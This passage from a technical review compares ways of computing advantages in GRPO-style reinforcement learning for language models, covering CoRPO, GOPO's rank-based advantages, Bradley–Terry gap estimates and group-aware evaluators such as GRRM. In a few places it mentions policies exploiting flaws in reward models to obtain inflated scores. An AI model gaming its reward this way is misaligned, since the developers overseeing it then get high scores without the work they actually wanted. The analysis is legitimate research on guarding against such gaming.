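In their experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, standardizing the rewards separately gave higher accuracy at a given response length than standardizing the total. Their full method, which also relaxes the penalty on hard problems, cut the average response from 10,280 to 6,097 tokens and raised average accuracy from 48.6% to 50.2%. Separate standardization restores the developer's weight, but the penalties still don't depend on how large the differences in length are, so four correct answers of 100 to 130 tokens get the same penalties as four of 1,000 to 1,300.

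Rewards for things other than length can cause the same problem. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the same cancellation for agents that get a small extra reward at every step for accurate predictions. Standardization scaled this reward up to full size, and training collapsed.

Other researchers standardize each reward separately because adding the rewards first loses information. If one response is correct but badly formatted and another is wrong but well formatted, their totals can be equal, and GRPO then gives them equal advantages. *GDPO* (2026) standardizes each reward within the group, adds the results and standardizes again over the batch, so more combinations of rewards get distinct advantages. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that standardizing the total discards all differences between responses with the same total, and that standardizing each reward separately generally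 doesn't.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer wants. If the total reward already expresses the right trade-off, two responses with equal totals are equally good and should get equal advantages. Separate standardization changes the trade-off according to how common each quality is. If 1 response in 16 is correct and half are well formatted, being correct raises the advantage by 4.1 and good formatting raises it by 2, even if the developer values them equally. The ratio changes again once most responses are correct.

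### Wrong answers that beat their group

Subtracting the group's mean causes a different problem when rewards are graded. Suppose a badly wrong answer scores −2, a mildly wrong one −1, and right answers score above zero. If a group scores −2, −2, −2 and −1, its mean is −1.75, so the mildly wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.75. GRPO reinforces it because the others were worse. This can't happen with right-or-wrong rewards, because every wrong answer gets the lowest possible score.

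In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases while training Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct. The model rated its confidence in each solution. It received a reward of 1 or 0.5 for favoring the correct one, depending on how clearly it did so, and −1 or −2 otherwise. In one batch from early in training, 18% of responses were wrong but had a positive advantage.

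Their method replaces the group's mean with a baseline that can't fall below a threshold for correctness:

b = max(threshold, group mean).

With a threshold of 0, the four answers above get advantages of −2, −2, −2 and −1, so none is reinforced. Once the model's answers improve enough to raise their mean reward above the threshold, the method works like GRPO again and compares right answers with one another. The share of responses scored against the group's mean rose from about 30% to 80% during training.

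| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

Averaged over 16 attempts, CoRPO's accuracy was slightly lower on the kind of problem it trained on and slightly higher on the other kind. Garg and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting, but they give no error bars for these averages, and the differences are small, with one only 0.2 points.

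CoRPO's guarantee that no wrong answer gets a positive advantage doesn't stop a wrong answer from becoming more likely. A constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, and CoRPO's baseline is constant as long as every group's mean is below the threshold. Suppose a tabular policy gives a badly wrong answer 75% of the time and a mildly wrong one 25% of the time. With a baseline of 0, every sample lowers the probability of its own answer and raises the other's. The badly wrong answer gets pushed down more often and twice as hard, so on average the mildly wrong answer gains probability, just as it would with the group's mean as the baseline.

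That is the right direction if the scores can be trusted, since −1 is better than −2. But Garg and colleagues designed CoRPO for scores that reliably separate right answers from wrong ones but grade them unreliably. CoRPO changes the effect of individual samples, and also changes the average update when some groups are above the threshold and others are below it. Lowering the probability of the sampled wrong answers spreads probability over answers the model has not tried, including right ones, instead of concentrating it on the best wrong answer so far.

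The mean reward of a small group can be a poor estimate of the model's success rate, even when answers are scored only 1 or 0. With eight responses and a success rate of 95%, any group that contains a wrong answer has a mean of at most 0.875. The wrong answer's advantage is then no lower than −0.875, although its true advantage is −0.95. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that when a group has mixed results, GRPO on average penalizes wrong answers to easy prompts too little and rewards right answers to hard prompts too little. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias. The researchers report better results on five mathematics benchmarks after reweighting the advantages using a running estimate of the model's ability. But across all groups, including those with identical results, the errors in the mean cancel on average, so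 the bias doesn't by itself change what training optimizes.

### What the optimizer absorbs

The optimizer and gradient clipping can also control the size of updates, without any change to the rewards. Most developers train neural networks with an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each component of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If every reward is ten times as large from the start, the gradient and the divisor both grow tenfold, and the step stays almost the same. Gradient clipping has a similar effect because it shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit, while keeping its direction.

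Neither method can correct the relative spacing of rewards. In the three-response example, the proxy lowers the probability of the middle response, which the true rewards would raise, and rescaling the gradient doesn't turn that decrease into an increase. Adam also can't compensate for a change in reward scale if the objective includes a KL penalty, because the penalty doesn't scale with the rewards.

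Rare large values can also slow learning. In one of the Pop-Art experiments, a network learned to output numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth target was 65,535. Ordinary gradient descent needed a small step size to stay stable on the large targets, so it learned slowly from the rest. RMSprop, an optimizer that rescales gradients much as Adam does, performed about the same, while Pop-Art did much better.

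Gradient clipping can change the relative weight of prompts if they are in different batches. In the brevity example, the gradients of the dosage question and the two casual questions are in the ratio −10 to 1 to 1. If all three are in one batch, they add up to −8, and clipping shrinks this sum without changing its sign, so the model still learns to answer thoroughly. If each question is in its own batch and the clipping limit equals the size of a casual question's gradient, clipping changes the ratio to −1 to 1 to 1, and the model learns to be brief.

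## When the size of a score cannot be trusted

Even if the true gaps in quality between responses matter, a developer has to train on the gaps between a reward model's scores, and those may be wrong. Replacing the scores with ranks makes sense if the errors in the gaps do more harm than losing the information in them.

### What comparisons reveal about gaps

Bradley–Terry training infers the gap between two responses from how often people prefer one to the other. If people choose the better response with probability p, it leads by

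r(better) − r(worse) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

If n people compare the same two responses, the standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). For 100 comparisons, that gives:

| Share who prefer the better response | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.01 |

When people are almost evenly split between two responses, the data show that the gap between the responses' scores is small, but not which response is better. If nearly everyone agrees, the order is certain but the size of the gap isn't. For example, if all 100 people prefer the same response, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and we can conclude only that the true gap is probably larger than 3.5.

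Preference datasets often contain only one comparison for each pair. The reward model's loss on that comparison is −log σ(gap), which keeps falling as the score gap widens, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.02 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. Disagreement among similar pairs limits the gap. If people prefer the more detailed answer in three out of four similar pairs, the network can't separate the wins from the losses, and its gap settles near 1.1. Without such disagreement, the gap depends largely on how long training lasts and how strongly the developer regularizes the network.

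More data would not solve every problem, because these gaps measure how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer an answer without a spelling mistake. In another pair, one answer gives the wrong dosage of a medicine, but four in five annotators miss the error and guess, so only 60% prefer the correct answer. Bradley–Terry training then assigns a gap of 4.6 to the spelling mistake and 0.4 to the dosage error. Willingness-to-pay labels are meant to measure importance directly, while order consistency requires only the right order, not accurate gaps.

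### GOPO's evenly spaced advantages

*GOPO*, which researchers at Cornell and Columbia released in February 2026, carries the second approach through to the policy update. Group Ordinal Policy Optimization is GRPO with a different advantage. It sorts the G responses to a prompt by score and gives the one in place k

A = 2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1).

With eight responses, the advantages are +2, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2, regardless of the scores. The designer chooses this spacing, as in fitness shaping.

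The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, chatting, and following instructions, and open reward models scored the responses. For the first two tasks, GPT-5 compared GOPO's responses with GRPO's on five criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness, and the response that was better on most of them won. The table shows GOPO's win rates, averaged over three sampling temperatures. The last column gives the step at which GOPO reached GRPO's final validation reward.

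| Model and task | Win rate, all checkpoints | Win rate, last checkpoint | Steps to match GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, summaries | 57% | 56% | 100 of 200 |
| 8B, chat | 53% | 57% | 125 of 200 |
| 4B, summaries | 53% | 51% | 125 of about 250 |
| 4B, chat | 53% | 54% | 175 of about 250 |
| 1.7B, summaries | 55% | 56% | 250 of 500 |
| 1.7B, chat | 51% | 52% | – |

GOPO's training and validation rewards were higher than GRPO's throughout. The 1.7-billion-parameter model also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions that a program can check. GOPO improved judged quality modestly but fairly consistently, and it needed far fewer training steps.

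### Better information or bigger steps?

GOPO's advantages are also larger than GRPO's, which could explain the faster progress without any benefit from ranks. If the random parts of the sampled responses' gradients are uncorrelated and equally large, the squared noise in the update is proportional to the mean squared advantage. Standardization makes that mean exactly 1. For GOPO it is

4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)),

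or 1.71 with eight responses. The advantages are therefore about 1.31 times as large as GRPO's, by the same factor on every prompt.

*GOPO* gives a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and reports no tuning for either method. An optimizer such as Adam can't fully compensate for the larger advantages, because the objective includes a KL penalty. Multiplying the advantages by 1.31 has the same effect on the optimum as weakening the penalty by 24%. The paper also reports that GOPO's policies diverge faster from the starting model and links this to their faster convergence.

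For typical groups, size may be almost the only difference. Take eight scores spaced as a normal distribution would space them on average, and divide GOPO's advantages by 1.31 so that the two methods have the same mean square:

| | Best | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.64 | +0.98 | +0.55 | +0.18 |
| GOPO | +2.00 | +1.43 | +0.86 | +0.29 |
| GOPO, rescaled | +1.53 | +1.09 | +0.65 | +0.22 |

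The other four are the same with minus signs. The correlation between the two sets is 0.995. Real groups are less regular, so ranks will sometimes differ more from standardized scores.

The comparison also favors GOPO because it let GOPO's policies move further from their starting models. For the two larger models, training stopped when GOPO's policy had diverged from its starting model as much as the smallest model had after 500 steps. GRPO's policies stopped at the same step, after diverging less. When GOPO's policy was instead taken from the step where it matched GRPO's final validation reward, it beat the final GRPO policy only 50% to 53% of the time. We would expect this result if both methods followed nearly the same path and GOPO moved along it faster.

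### Two studies that kept the gaps

GOPO presents it as a strength that ranks "amplify even small but reliable ordinal differences". Two other teams found that training improved when they stopped amplifying small differences.

The first result comes from an ablation in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses per prompt and quality scores from a Bradley–Terry-style reward model. They ran GRPO with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation, both for the quality score alone and for two rewards that multiplied it by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with other models' answers on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 and on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard.

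| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without | Arena-Hard, with division | Arena-Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × difference in wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Leaving out the division helped in five of the six comparisons. The Arena-Hard intervals for quality alone just overlap, at 57.6–65.6% and 64.6–70.8%.

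The paper explains the gain with a simple model in which a score is the true quality f plus noise with variance τ². The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly Var(f) + τ². Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this variance to 1 on every prompt, so when the responses are about equally good, it magnifies mostly noise.

Leaving out the division also changes the overall size of the advantages. The paper lists one learning rate for these runs and no correction for the change in scale, so some of the gain could come from a better overall step size.

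*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does correct for scale. Its reward lies between 0 and 1 and combines a language model's judgments on a checklist written for each prompt, an overall grade and, where possible, automatic checks of requirements such as length. The method subtracts the group's mean from each reward and multiplies the result by 6, which keeps the advantages about as large as standardized ones. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 give advantages of −3, 0 and +3, while rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 give −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Standardization would give −1.22, 0 and +1.22 for both groups.

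Weng and colleagues tested this choice by training a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with a Qwen3 model as the evaluator. The two versions improved at about the same rate at first, but the one with fixed scaling later improved faster and reached a higher peak in both training reward and validation reward on IFEval. They present the results only as curves and call the run a diagnostic, since its evaluator was not the one they used in their main experiments. This is only one comparison, but it controls better for step size.

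They also measured how noisy such an evaluator can be by taking 100 prompts with 16 fixed responses each and scoring every group ten times. The sign of a response's advantage changed between scorings 18.6% of the time without the automatic checks and 11.8% with them. The evaluator also ranked a response that met fewer of the checkable requirements above one that met more in 14.8% of cases without the checks and 3.1% with them.

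These results are compatible with GOPO's, because GOPO's experiments compare ranks with standardized scores, while the other two compare raw gaps with standardized scores. Ranks and raw gaps could both improve on standardized scores. But the explanations conflict, because ranks enlarge small differences just as standardization does.

### Small errors everywhere, or a few huge ones

Suppose four responses have true scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, and the evaluator adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. It will score the worst response above the best about a third of the time, and put any two neighboring responses in the wrong order 44% of the time. On another prompt, the errors are the same size, but the true scores are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9.

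| | Near-tied prompt | Clear-cut prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the observed variance that reflects true quality | 6% | 98% |
| Mean squared advantage, raw gaps | 0.002 | 0.087 |
| Mean squared advantage, standardized | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared advantage, GOPO's ranks | 2.22 | 2.22 |

Ranks and standardized scores give both prompts the same influence, although the differences on the first, near-tied prompt are almost all noise. With raw gaps, that prompt contributes only about 2% of the total squared advantage. Its individual gaps are uninformative, but their small size correctly indicates that the differences matter little.

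The harm from noise depends on whether the noise changes each time a response is scored. A language-model judge that samples its answers makes partly new errors each time, which tend to cancel over many updates and mainly slow training down. A conventional reward model repeats the same error every time it scores a given response. Training on ranks then pushes the policy toward the mistake at full strength whenever that response comes up. Training on raw score gaps pushes it in the same direction but only weakly, and a KL penalty can hold back most of that push.

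Ranks work better than raw scores when a few scores are far too high. Suppose seven responses have accurate scores, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and an eighth scores 10 by exploiting a flaw in the reward model.

| | Flawed response | Best of the other seven | Worst of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage, raw gaps | +8.31 | −0.69 | −1.69 |
| Advantage, standardized | +2.63 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
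| Advantage, GOPO's ranks | +2.00 | +1.43 | −2.00 |

If advantages use raw score gaps, the flawed response dominates the update for this prompt and perhaps for the whole batch, and the good responses lose probability along with the bad. Using ranks reduces this effect and still makes the best accurate response more likely. But the policy still learns the flaw, because the flawed response still gets the largest advantage.

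These two kinds of error match the two ends of the Bradley–Terry table. When opinion is split, the order is doubtful and the small gap is informative, so replacing the gap with a rank discards useful information. Ranks lose little when nearly everyone agrees, because the order is reliable, and they prevent the extreme updates that could result from a gap several times too large. Which case matters more depends on the reward model and the responses the policy produces. Kwa and colleagues found roughly normal scores in the one open reward model they examined, which suggests that extreme scores are rare at the start of training. Extreme scores may become more common later, because policies can learn to produce whatever scores highest.

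A developer can also guard against both by subtracting the group's median instead of its mean and capping the result at 1. The flawed response would then get +1 and the best of the other seven +0.42. Responses to the near-tied prompt would still get advantages of a few hundredths.

### Evaluators that see the whole group

Another option is to improve the evaluator. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a machine translation evaluator that reads up to four translations of the same text together. It writes a comparison of the translations, ranks them, and then assigns scores that agree with the ranking.

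Judges that see one translation at a time tend to give full marks too often. Across seven test sets, DeepSeek-R1 gave the maximum score to 19–47% of translations when it judged them one at a time, and to 3–13% when it judged them in groups. If every translation in a group gets full marks, GRPO gets no training signal from that group.

GRRM focuses on ranking, but its training also teaches it spacing. It started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which first learned to imitate group judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for the share of pairs it put in the right order, counting ties. A second reward, with the same maximum, depended on the gaps between scores. Each pair earned 1 point if the difference between its two scores was exactly right, 0.6 if it was off by one, 0.2 if it was off by two and nothing otherwise.

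GRRM averaged 62.5% ranking accuracy on five ordinary test sets, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data averaged 62.8%. GRRM's lead came from a sixth set full of idioms, slang and specialist terms, where it scored 73.9% and the Bradley–Terry model scored 58.8%.

The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues used these evaluators to train a translation policy. The table shows quality scores out of 100 from a separate language-model judge. The "single-translation judge" is a model they trained to score each translation on its own.

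| Reward for policy training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Bradley–Terry model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Single-translation judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

The policies trained with the other two evaluators often answered in English when the task required another language. An evaluator that rewards this ranks a useless response above a useful one, so GRRM's advantage here comes at least partly from better ordering. Yang and colleagues don't compare training on GRRM's scores with training on ranks derived from those scores, so their results don't show whether the sizes of the gaps between scores help the policy.

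Those gaps also have no common scale across prompts. GRRM's scores mostly reflect small stylistic differences when the translations are similar and serious errors when they are not, so a two-point lead can come from a difference in style or a serious error. In the brevity example, an evaluator like this could make a casual question count as much as the dosage question even before GRPO standardizes the scores. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the related weakness that the best translation in a bad group may still get a high score.

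### Evaluators that output probabilities

An evaluator can also report the uncertainty in its score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. If the model gives a response a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of an 8, the score is the average, 7, and the spread of the ratings shows the uncertainty. For each pair of responses compared by a person, training maximizes the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response is higher than one drawn for the other.

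A limited scale keeps the gap between two scores finite, but it does not determine the gap's size. If the model puts all its probability on a rating of 6 for the preferred response and 5 for the other, the probability of the right order is already 1, and ratings of 9 and 1 would not raise it. According to the paper, training still tends to push the two responses toward opposite ends of the scale, so a single comparison can produce a gap much larger than the evidence supports.

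The paper's remedy is to label some responses as good, normal or bad and train the model to put its probability on scores of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. The average mismatch between the model's confidence in these three levels and its accuracy was 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% with the quality labels added. This shows that the three levels have a fairly stable meaning, but not that the step from 7 to 8 reflects the same gain in quality as the step from 4 to 5.

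With the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Bradley–Terry training was 1.1 to 2.1 points less accurate across the benchmarks. These benchmarks test how well a model ranks pairs or picks the best of several responses, so they give little evidence of whether the gaps between its scores would suit policy-gradient training.

Averaging the ratings into one score discards information about uncertainty that policy training could use. Suppose each response's advantage were its average probability of beating the other responses in its group, minus one half. In the earlier example, if the size of the evaluator's errors were known, the best response on the near-tied prompt would get about +0.11 and the best on the clear-cut prompt about +0.50. No response could get more than +0.50, however extreme its score. This would give near ties little influence, as raw gaps do, and limit the influence of outliers,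 as ranks do.

This would still measure confidence, not importance, so a developer trading one prompt off against another would still need to know how much each improvement matters.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would compare ranks, standardized scores and raw gaps in one setup. One strong reward model would stand in for the true reward, and the policies would train on distorted copies of its scores:

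- small errors added to every score, fixed for each response;
- a few scores multiplied by ten;
- a smooth stretching of the scale that keeps the order intact.

The researchers would give all three methods the same mean squared advantage over a batch and tune the learning rate separately for each. They would compare true reward at equal KL divergence over several runs, recording results separately for near-tied and clear-cut prompts. If the account above is right, raw gaps should perform best when errors are small, mostly because of the near-tied prompts, and ranks should perform best when there are a few huge errors. Stretching the scale leaves ranks unchanged, so it would show how much worse raw gaps perform when their sizes are systematically wrong but their order is right.

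Repeating the GRPO runs with every advantage multiplied by 1.31 would test GOPO's result with much less compute. If GRPO reached the same validation rewards in as few steps as GOPO, larger updates would be enough to explain GOPO's speed. If GOPO still led at equal divergence from the starting model, the ranks themselves would explain its lead.
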